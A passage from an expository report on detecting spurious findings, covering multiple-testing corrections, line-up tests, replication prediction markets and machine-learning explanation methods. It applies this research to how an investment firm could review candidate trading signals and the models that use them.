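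Zgraggen then added a confirmation step, translating each observation into a formal statistical test. The tests used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false findings below a chosen level. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit:

limit for the k-th smallest p-value = (k ÷ number of tests) × chosen level

The procedure finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, then accepts that result and every one ranked above it. With 20 tests and a chosen level of 5%, the smallest p-value has a limit of 0.25% and the second smallest has a limit of 0.5%. These are the average shares of each student's positive findings that were false:

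| Check | False findings |
|---|---|
| Student's judgement alone | 73.8% |
| Test on the same data | 11.0% |
| Test on the same data, counting unreported comparisons | 6.2% |
| Test on new data | 4.6% |

The test on the same data let through too many false findings because the students had already looked at many other relationships. The researchers went through recordings and eye-tracking data with each student and identified 620 comparisons that the students had made but not reported, four for every reported observation. Once the correction included these, it worked almost as well as collecting new data. An investment firm could get much of this benefit by having its software log every variant an analyst tests.

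The figure of 620 may still be too low. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) disputes the assumption that looking at a graph is a single test. A viewer can check for many things at once, and may not realize they were checking for some of them until one looks wrong.

Human judgement added almost nothing to the tests in this study. A student was right and all the tests were wrong in only one of the 155 cases. Students who rated their own statistical background more highly were no more accurate, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 28.

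### Incentives and displays of uncertainty

The students had no reason to be cautious, and their charts did not show how uncertain an average was. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems in an online experiment with 180 people. Participants played a manager who sees the profits of 20 of the 200 stores in each region and has to say which regions are profitable on average. They judged 12, 16 or 20 regions at a time.

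Participants won 50 points for marking a profitable region and lost 150 for marking an unprofitable one. If they left a region unmarked, they won 10 points if it was unprofitable and lost 40 if it was profitable. With these payoffs, marking a region is worthwhile only if the participant is at least 64% sure that it is profitable. The researchers chose the points to encourage people to keep false discoveries to 25% of the regions they marked.

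One group saw a dot for each store, another saw the average with an interval around it, and a third saw a bell curve showing how uncertain the average was. False discoveries made up 39% of the regions marked by the interval group and 34% of those marked by the bell-curve group. The rate would have been 43% to 46% for a statistical test with no correction for the number of regions, and 5% to 17% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The group that saw only dots did worse than the uncorrected test.

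All three groups had the same incentives, so the study can't show how much the incentives helped. The better displays also led people to miss more of the profitable regions, so at least part of the improvement came from a higher threshold for selecting a region. Still, 32% of the people who saw bell curves, and none of those who saw dots, finished with a positive average score, close to what the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would have earned.

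Only two of the 180 participants described adjusting in advance for the number of regions, and the rate of false positives did not fall when there were more regions to judge. More participants became cautious after losing points. Nine reported making some random guesses, in some cases because they had given up.

### Hiding the real chart among decoys

Buja and colleagues proposed the line-up method, named after the police procedure, to turn a visual impression into a valid test. An analyst hides a plot of the real data among 19 null plots, which show data simulated on the assumption that there is nothing to find. A viewer who has never seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If there is nothing to find, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05. If three independent viewers all pick it, the p-value is 1 in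 8,000.

One of their examples shows why the decoys are needed. They plotted wages against years of work for three racial groups of men who had dropped out of high school, and made the null plots by randomly reassigning the men's race. The real plot showed a difference between the groups, but one null plot had such a striking dip at around eight years of experience that Buja and colleagues suspected many readers would choose it instead. An analyst who saw only that plot might well have tried to explain the dip.

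Buja and colleagues also suggest showing analysts a series of null plots and counting how often they report a discovery, which gives a direct estimate of their false-alarm rate. They call this the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. The administrator should leave open the possibility that the real plot is in the series, because analysts who know every plot is random will not behave as they usually do.

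In some settings, viewers of a line-up can match a formal test. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013) compared the two on simple regressions in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*. According to the summary by Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, viewers were about as good as a t-test at detecting the effect of a single variable, and much better when contaminated data broke the test's assumptions. Majumder and colleagues nevertheless considered a line-up unnecessary where a suitable formal test exists.

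Li and colleagues studied plots of residuals, the errors that remain after a model has made its predictions. They found that conventional tests often rejected a model for flaws too small to matter, while viewers of a line-up were more likely to let such flaws pass. This tolerance is useful for checking a model but a serious handicap for finding trading signals, which are themselves tiny effects. Even the good signals in Qu and colleagues' study would look like a shapeless cloud on a scatterplot.

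A line-up would be more useful to an investment firm for finding faults in data, such as a single month that produced most of a strategy's profit. The decoys would have to come from the same kind of search as the candidate. If the candidate was the best of 1,000 signals, each decoy should be the best of 1,000 worthless ones. Otherwise the candidate would stand out just because it had been selected.

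A computer can also be the viewer. In 2010 Hasanhodzic and colleagues suggested that the human eye might have a crucial advantage over computers in recognising such patterns. But *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) describes a model that scores how far a residual plot departs from what a sound regression would produce. In a line-up of 20 plots, the model rejects the regression if the real plot scores higher than all 19 null plots.

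### Learning from quick answers

Some of these skills improve with practice. In *A Randomized Trial in a Massive Online Open Course*, Fisher, Anderson and colleagues (2014) showed scatterplots to 2,039 statistics students and asked which relationships were statistically significant. On their first attempt, the students recognised 47% of the significant relationships and wrongly accepted 25% of the non-significant ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. On later attempts they recognised more of the significant relationships but were no better at rejecting those that were not. Adding a trend line made students more likely to call a relationship significant, whether or not it was.

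Hasanhodzic and colleagues believe that immediate feedback explains their players' success. Online players' accuracy was higher in the last fifth of guesses than in the first fifth in seven of the eight contests with shuffled charts. For the US dollar index, it rose from 69% to 75%. These gains are only suggestive, because nobody played without feedback. In the eighth contest, based on corporate bond prices from 1941 to 2009, accuracy fell from 79% to 59%. The smoothness of real prices changes over time, so a rule players learned from earlier charts may have stopped working.

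Investment reviewers get much worse feedback than players in the game, who received a definite answer within about 25 seconds. Suppose a reviewer accepts a signal that truly earns 40 basis points a month. With the typical five-year standard error of 45 basis points, the signal would have about an 81% chance of showing a profit after five years, compared with 50% for a worthless signal. A profit would therefore be weak evidence that the reviewer had been right, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. Sarma and colleagues suspect that analysts whose feedback is delayed or ambiguous will be less likely to correct for the number of patterns they examine.

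A firm could give its reviewers faster feedback by mixing test cases into their normal work. Some could be worthless signals built from shuffled data, and others old signals whose later returns the firm already knows. The reviewers would learn the right answers the same day, and the firm would learn the reviewers' hit rates and false-alarm rates. The test cases would need to resemble the signals that reviewers normally see, because people can learn rules that work only on the kind of case they practised on. A player who had learned in one contest that the smoother chart was real would have lost the next contest by applying the same rule.

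## Forecasting which research findings will replicate

The strongest evidence that people can detect spurious patterns comes from researchers who predicted which published studies would hold up when other teams repeated them, usually with more participants. The researchers made their forecasts before anyone had seen the new results, so hindsight could not help them.

### How the forecasts work

Forecasters can read the original paper and the plan for the replication. They state a probability of success in a survey, then trade in a prediction market, where a contract pays one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. At the end they exchange their tokens for money. A final price of 0.7 means the traders collectively put the chance of success at about 70%. A replication usually counts as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

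These markets are small, so a computer program stands ready to trade with anyone at any time. A trader who moves the price receives

payoff if the finding replicates = b × ln(new price ÷ old price)

payoff if it does not = b × ln((1 − new price) ÷ (1 − old price))

The constant b sets the size of the stakes. Suppose that b is 100, the price is 0.5, and a trader thinks the chance of success is 70%. Moving the price to 0.7 wins 34 tokens on success and loses 51 on failure, for an expected gain of 8. Moving it to 0.9 has an expected loss of 7. Traders do best by moving the price to the probability they believe, whereas an analyst who exaggerates to an investment committee may face no penalty.

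### Results for 103 findings

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran the first of these projects, on psychology papers from 2008. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues followed with projects on laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals (2016) and social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018). *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts from these three projects with those for Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology studies. A forecast counts as correct if it was above 50% for a finding that replicated or below 50% for one that did not. The last column shows the score for always predicting whichever outcome turned out to be more common.

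| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

In economics, the traders' forecasts were no more accurate than predicting success every time. In psychology, the survey forecasts were less accurate than predicting failure every time, although nobody knew in advance that failure would be more common. Forecasters were also too optimistic. The average market price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated.

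*Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), a post on the research statistics blog Replication Index, reports that traders accepted 47 of the 50 findings that replicated and 25 of the 53 that did not. These counts give a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 47%, for a likelihood ratio of 2. The traders' rejections were more informative. They rejected 28 of the 53 failures but only three of the 50 successes, so a finding that failed was nearly nine times as likely to be rejected as one that replicated.

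A failed replication does not prove the original finding was spurious, because the new experiment can miss a real effect. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, point out that if replications have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, even a perfect forecaster will sometimes mispredict the result. Some of the traders' 25 false alarms may have been correct judgements.

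The market got a larger share of answers right than the survey did, but that difference could be luck. Its prices were significantly closer to the outcomes on average. A firm could probably get most of the market's benefit by asking reviewers for private probabilities and averaging them.

### What a formula can do

The forecasters had access to the original statistics, so their success does not show that they could judge plausibility. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. Someone using only that cutoff would have classified 72% of the findings correctly, one finding fewer than the market.

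| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 94% | 47% | 2.0 |
| Survey | 96% | 62% | 1.5 |
| p-value rule | 70% | 26% | 2.7 |

The rule has the highest likelihood ratio because its threshold is stricter. Under the model of two overlapping bell curves, if traders had required a price high enough to lower their false-alarm rate to 26%, they would still have accepted about 84% of the genuine findings, compared with the rule's 70%. That estimate depends heavily on the three genuine findings they rejected, but it agrees with a regression by Replication Index in which the market forecast and the p-value rule each added information that the other lacked.

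Altmejd and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on 131 replications, using features such as sample size and the number of authors. It correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate about 70% of the time. The most important features were the p-value, the effect size and the statistical power calculated from them. A version that used only the p-value and effect size was less accurate, so other features helped too. Findings about interactions, where one variable changes the effect of another, replicated in 8 of 41 cases, compared with 48 of 90 for other findings. A reviewer could be similarly suspicious of a signal that works only for small companies or only when interest rates are rising.

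A more recent formula uses only test statistics. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, first estimate how large the true effects in a field tend to be. They then calculate which true effects could have produced a given p-value and how often a replication would detect each one. For example, if true effects vary as much as noise does, about half of an original result should remain, as in the earlier model of stock returns. A replication with the same number of participants then has only a 21% chance of success after an original test statistic of 1.96. Vu and Faridani's own estimates of the chance of success after a p-value of 0.05 range from 10% in social science to 25% in experimental economics.

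They compared their formula with the markets on 70 findings, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. The formula scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220, neither much better than the 0.25 that someone would score by always answering 50%. The formula did better in economics, the two tied in psychology, and the markets did better on the experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

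### What people add

People most clearly outdid statistical forecasts on a set of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, found that every experiment that replicated had a higher prediction market price than every experiment that failed. If prices had been unrelated to outcomes, the chance of this ordering would have been 1 in 203,490. Pawel and Held's own statistical forecasts, which used the original effect sizes and the sample sizes, were close to useless on the same experiments. Altmejd and colleagues had registered their model's predictions for this set in advance, and 71% were correct, compared with 86% of the market's.

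The size of the market's advantage over the formulas is uncertain. Pawel and Held report a Brier score of 0.114 for the market on these experiments, while Vu and Faridani report 0.190. The market beat the formulas in both analyses, but Pawel and Held found no such advantage in economics.

The traders may also have used information other than plausibility, such as the authors' reputations or news of earlier failed replications, but they did not always use what was available. Replication Index describes a study on whether people rate their lives differently if they are first asked about their marriage. The market gave the study a 72% chance of replicating, even though an earlier literature review had shown that its result was unusual, and the replication failed.

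Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, came closer to isolating judgements of plausibility. They asked 233 people without a psychology PhD about 27 findings, 14 of which had replicated. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* explains that one group read only the hypothesis, the method and the main result. A second group also learned how strong the original evidence was, both as a number and in words such as "moderate evidence". The first group was right 59% of the time and the second 67%.

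Answering "yes" every time would have been right 52% of the time. Judging plausibility from a plain description raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, and the statistical evidence raised it by another eight. In the pooled projects, the p-value rule alone was 21 points more accurate than always predicting failure. The comparison is rough because the findings differed, but it suggests that most of the accuracy available to forecasters comes from the statistics. Plausibility adds a little in general and perhaps much more for striking claims like those *Nature* and *Science* publish.

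Expertise may not matter much either. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025), groups discussed and judged whether claims from early pandemic research would replicate. Beginners classified 69% of the replicated claims correctly and experienced participants 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Forecasts on a larger scale

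The American defence research agency DARPA funded a much bigger test, SCORE, whose main results appeared in April 2026. Researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers in 62 journals, including finance journals. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports attempts to replicate 164 of these papers. About 49% succeeded, and the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

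*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) describes two teams that collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers. One ran surveys and prediction markets, and the other had small groups discuss each claim before giving their estimates. On the 37 replications used for scoring, the markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. Both had an AUC of 0.76, meaning a randomly chosen successful replication had a 76% chance of receiving a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. With only 37 outcomes, the markets' 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points, but it matches the earlier result almost exactly.

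In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. They knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random. Of the top 12, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom 12. The traders were therefore right about 18 of these 24 experiments, or 75%. This is hardly better than markets achieve on whole sets of findings, even though the traders had rated these 24 more confidently than the rest.

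An investment firm could likewise use its reviewers' probabilities to decide which signals to test first on new data. The random picks matter because they give every signal some chance of being tested, including those with middling probabilities, which would otherwise never provide evidence about the reviewers.

### Forecasts by machines

SCORE also tested three automated systems that their developers had designed to predict what human experts would say. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability*, found that the systems could not separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. The systems did reproduce the general spread of the experts' estimates, which is evidently much easier than acquiring the experts' ability.

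The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated much of SCORE, then ran a public competition in three rounds. No team beat the Brier score of 0.25 in the first round, but every team's best model did in the second. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on those two rounds, median accuracy rose from 51% to 63% and median AUC from 0.53 to 0.66. In the second round, teams could train their models on first-round outcomes, which came from the same programme.

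Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only eight of the 15 teams beat a score of 0.25 in the third round, which drew on a separate project about health behaviour. The models still had some ability to rank the claims, since 61% of those they rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. But they were overconfident, possibly because they had learned from the earlier rounds to expect more claims to replicate. The round had only 41 claims, so the decline may be partly due to chance. The organisers think such forecasts must consistently score below 0.20 before they are a practical way to assess research.

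Combining people with machines has not solved the problem yet. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a market shared by human and artificial traders. According to a review on PREreview, the purely artificial market predicted that all 30 test claims would replicate, with prices between about 0.62 and 0.76. As a filter with a cutoff of 0.5, it would pass every claim and so have a likelihood ratio of 1. The mixed market had the smallest errors in some fields, but each field had only about five claims, too few for a reliable ranking.

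### Choosing real results and rating ideas

Language models have done much better at a different task. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, introduced BrainBench, a test made from abstracts of recent neuroscience papers. Each question shows two versions of an abstract with the same background and method but different results, one real and one altered. The 171 human experts chose the real version 63% of the time, and the language models averaged 81%. Even the experts who knew most about a question's topic scored only 66%.

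The researchers found no sign that the models had succeeded by remembering the papers. A greater difficulty is that the right answer in BrainBench is the result the paper reported, whether or not that result would replicate. Someone who knows what neuroscientists usually find will do well, even if some of those findings are wrong. A model could likewise become very good at recognising the signals that finance journals publish without being able to predict which will make money.

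Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues obtained a similar result with the older model GPT-4, in work published in *Nature* in 2026. Their 2024 working paper reported a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and the measured effects in 70 American survey experiments. AI models have also improved at general forecasting. A report cited in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) concluded that they had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. The replication competition is a closer parallel to filtering signals, because its models had to judge whether a reported result was true.

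Reviewers at an investment firm also judge ideas before there are any results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how well such judgements hold up once the ideas are carried out. In an earlier study, experts in language technology had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. The new study randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

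After researchers tried the ideas, scores for the language model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's ideas lost their original advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The final scores are still expert opinions, and the quality of the work may have varied between projects, but random assignment makes it unlikely that better researchers got the human ideas. The first reviewers had apparently responded to qualities that did not help in practice. A firm that asks people to grade a language model's economic mechanisms could have the same problem.

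### From published experiments to mined signals

Reviewers would be useful if they could judge signals as well as the traders judged experiments. In the earlier example, a test with a hurdle of 1.96 passed 40 genuine signals and 47.5 spurious ones. With a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 47%, reviewers would keep about 38 of the genuine signals and 22 of the spurious ones, raising the genuine share from 46% to 63%. A higher statistical hurdle that kept as many genuine signals would let through about 32 spurious ones.

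However, part of the traders' skill came from reading p-values, which the firm's test has already used. The rest came from plausibility or other knowledge, and probably helps less with signals. A replication study often tests one surprising claim about how people behave, and almost anyone has relevant experience, but few people have an intuition about a signal such as share issuance divided by capital expenditure.

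The p-value rule would also fail after a large search, because the best of 1,000 independent worthless signals has a 99% chance of passing it. A firm that used Vu and Faridani's formula instead would need to estimate the size of true effects separately for each kind of data, such as accounting ratios and ticker letters.

Firms would also struggle to find out whether their reviewers had this skill. The four pooled projects contained no return predictors, and a firm cannot test a predictor by rerunning the stock market with more participants. Suppose that reviewers with the traders' hit rate and false-alarm rate judged 103 signals, half of them genuine, and that the firm checked five years later which had made a profit. On the earlier figures, 81% of the genuine signals and 50% of the worthless ones would be profitable. The reviewers would have accepted 76% of the profitable signals and 60%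 of the unprofitable ones. Their likelihood ratio would appear to be about 1.3 instead of 2, and the difference between the two acceptance rates would be too small to rule out luck.

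## Using model explanations to find what a model relies on

A reviewer can judge a single signal by its definition, but a machine-learning model may combine dozens of inputs in ways that nobody wrote down, so the reviewer first has to find out what the model has learned. Explanation methods can help by indicating what a model's predictions depend on. They could be most useful against shortcuts, which a stricter statistical test does not remove.

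### Asthma patients and wolves in the snow

One well-known success began with a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The project also tried a less accurate model made of readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

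Asthma patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A model that sent them home because of that record would have endangered them. In Caruana (2017), *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk, the researchers notice the rule first and the doctors then explain it, although the story is often told as a triumph of medical expertise. Caruana writes, "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule."

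The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule. They knew ways to repair that fault, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other faults there might be. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs:

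risk score = constant + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

A reader can inspect every curve in the model and redraw any that look dangerous. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to read. Its curves again showed a lower risk for asthma patients, and also for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana adds heart disease to the list and suspects that these patients also received faster and more aggressive care. The rules from the 1990s did not include chest pain or heart disease, so the original audit found the asthma pattern but missed at least two other dangerous ones.

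Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. As Caruana points out, an insurer forecasting its costs would want the model to predict fewer deaths among asthma patients, because fewer of them die. A reviewer therefore has to know both what a model has learned and how the organisation will use it.

The other famous case involves an image classifier that nobody could read directly. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, which fits a simple model to imitate a complex one around a single prediction, to show that the classifier was recognising wolves by the snow in the background. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) recounts this case. Demonstrations like this suggested that reviewers could find shortcuts in almost any model, but Adebayo and colleagues note that in many of the successes,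 researchers had known or suspected the shortcut beforehand.

### Inputs, concepts and training examples

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it mattered to a prediction. The simplest version calculates how much the model's output would change if each input changed slightly. For an image, the result is a heat map of the important pixels. A variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their heat maps.

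SHAP, a method based on game theory, is a common choice for tables of numbers. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each input makes to the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a monthly return of 0.5% for a share without any inputs, 0.7% from valuation alone, 1.0% from momentum alone, and 1.6% from both. Valuation adds 0.2 percentage points if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is 0.4. Momentum adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, so its score is 0.7. The two scores and the starting 0.5% add up to the prediction of 1.6%.

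Concept methods test whether a prediction depends on something a person can name, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. In TCAV, the best-known of these methods, a reviewer collects example images of the concept, and a simple classifier learns to separate the model's internal representations of those images from its representations of others. This gives a direction inside the model that represents the concept. TCAV then calculates how much a small step in that direction raises the score for a particular diagnosis.

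The remaining approach ranks the training examples by their effect on a prediction. Influence functions estimate how the model's error on a new case would change if one training example had counted for slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of error on new case) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of error on training example)

The gradients measure how each error changes with the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. If the most influential training examples for a tagged X-ray all have tags too, the model is probably relying on the tag.

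All these methods require the reviewer to choose which images to inspect, which concepts to test, or which cases to trace back to the training data.

### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the methods help a reviewer who does not know what to look for. They trained models on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, after altering the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, the model predicted a person's age group, and the researchers put a hospital tag on the images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background.

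They then checked that each model really had learned the shortcut, using a measure they call the spurious score:

spurious score = P(model predicts the altered class once the signal is added, given that it predicted another class before)

If a model places 200 untagged X-rays outside the pre-puberty group, and adding the tag moves 180 of them into it, the model's score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if its scores for all the planted signals were below 0.1.

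The methods worked best when the researchers knew about a visible signal and tested for it. The heat maps for tagged hand X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means the two images are identical. For the blur, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripe when someone tested for them, but when someone tested only the bones that a radiologist would normally examine, its scores for the faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable.

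The heat maps also gave false alarms. When the researchers tested sound models, which ignored the tag, on tagged X-rays, the maps' similarity to the ideal map for a faulty model was still between 0.46 and 0.61. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a sound model.

The researchers also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to review models that identified dog breeds. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. Participants saw a model's predictions, with or without one kind of explanation, and said how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median answers:

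| Explanation | Unwarned, sound model | Unwarned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for unwarned participants, and that only TCAV led warned participants to reject a faulty model. The unwarned participants' median of 3 is the middle of the scale, so a firm following their advice would have had no clear reason to stop the faulty models.

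Unwarned participants who saw heat maps or concepts may have noticed a problem, since their median ratings were one point lower for faulty models than for sound ones. Among people who saw concepts, the warning lowered the median ratings of both models by one point, so it seems more likely to have made them stricter than better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and the paper's tests compare each explanation with predictions alone, not faulty models with sound ones. The computed results are better evidence that knowing the shortcut in advance helps.

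### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more information than Adebayo and colleagues' measures detect. They object that those measures are hard to interpret and use different units for different kinds of explanation. In one of their checks, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, close to the 1.000 that ideal heat maps scored.

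Their own measure replaces the human reviewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type, then tested whether it could tell from the remaining models' explanations which models were faulty. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ranges below cover three planted signals: a small square, a stripe and random noise.

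| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when the heat maps came from images of unrelated classes without the planted signal. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would help a person. Similarly, in Adebayo and colleagues' results for hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four heat-map methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between faulty and sound models. A reviewer with a single model has no second map for comparison and would not know which differences matter.

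The classifier learned from 140 models labelled as faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all had the same planted signal as those in the test. A reviewer would have no such examples of an unsuspected shortcut. An investment firm could create them for faults it has met before, for example by training some models on prices that are not adjusted for stock splits. The study does not show that a classifier trained on one kind of fault would recognise another.

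### A diagnostic model that judged by age

American regulators have hoped that doctors would catch a model's mistakes if they could see its reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

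Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone and six with the help of a model. The researchers used a standard model for three of the six and a deliberately biased one for the other three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of what the model was using.

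| Help from a model | Accuracy | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | n/a |
| Standard model | 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have recovered over half of the loss or none of it, but clearly not all of it.

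The maps did show the problem. In one example, the model highlighted the bones instead of the lungs, and bone density reveals a patient's age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. To use the map, a clinician had to notice that the bones were highlighted, work out that the model was estimating age, and disregard its advice. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants had not known that models could be systematically biased. They were also diagnosing patients rather than auditing a model, and they saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

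Heat maps can help people check a model's individual predictions. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which radiologists used a model to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who also saw heat maps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the model's predictions. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. A radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and decide whether it is a lesion. A reviewer of trading models has a task much closer to that of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, who had to draw a conclusion about the model itself.

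### Explanations written by language models

Many reviewers now read explanations in prose. Some systems use a language model to turn SHAP scores into a few sentences, while others ask a language model to explain its own answer. These explanations can be plausible but unfaithful, meaning they sound reasonable but do not reflect how the model reached its prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's spurious correlations. It describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and indirect tests can disagree.

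A faithful explanation can also mislead. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts a household's weekly electricity use. Two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote explanations of its SHAP scores. The same two models then acted as the readers, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

In one experiment, readers judged whether each prediction was reliable. The researchers had corrupted some of the inputs, making past electricity use look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. Readers identified 30% of the unreliable predictions without a written explanation but only 15% with one. Explanations also slightly raised their acceptance of reliable predictions, from 95% to 98%. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance therefore fell from about 1.4 to 1.2. The explanations accurately described what the model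 had done with the corrupted inputs, which made the results sound sensible.

The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the other four experiments. In one, some readers received an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raised confidence. The effect was small, though, and for the wrong explanations it was not quite statistically significant.

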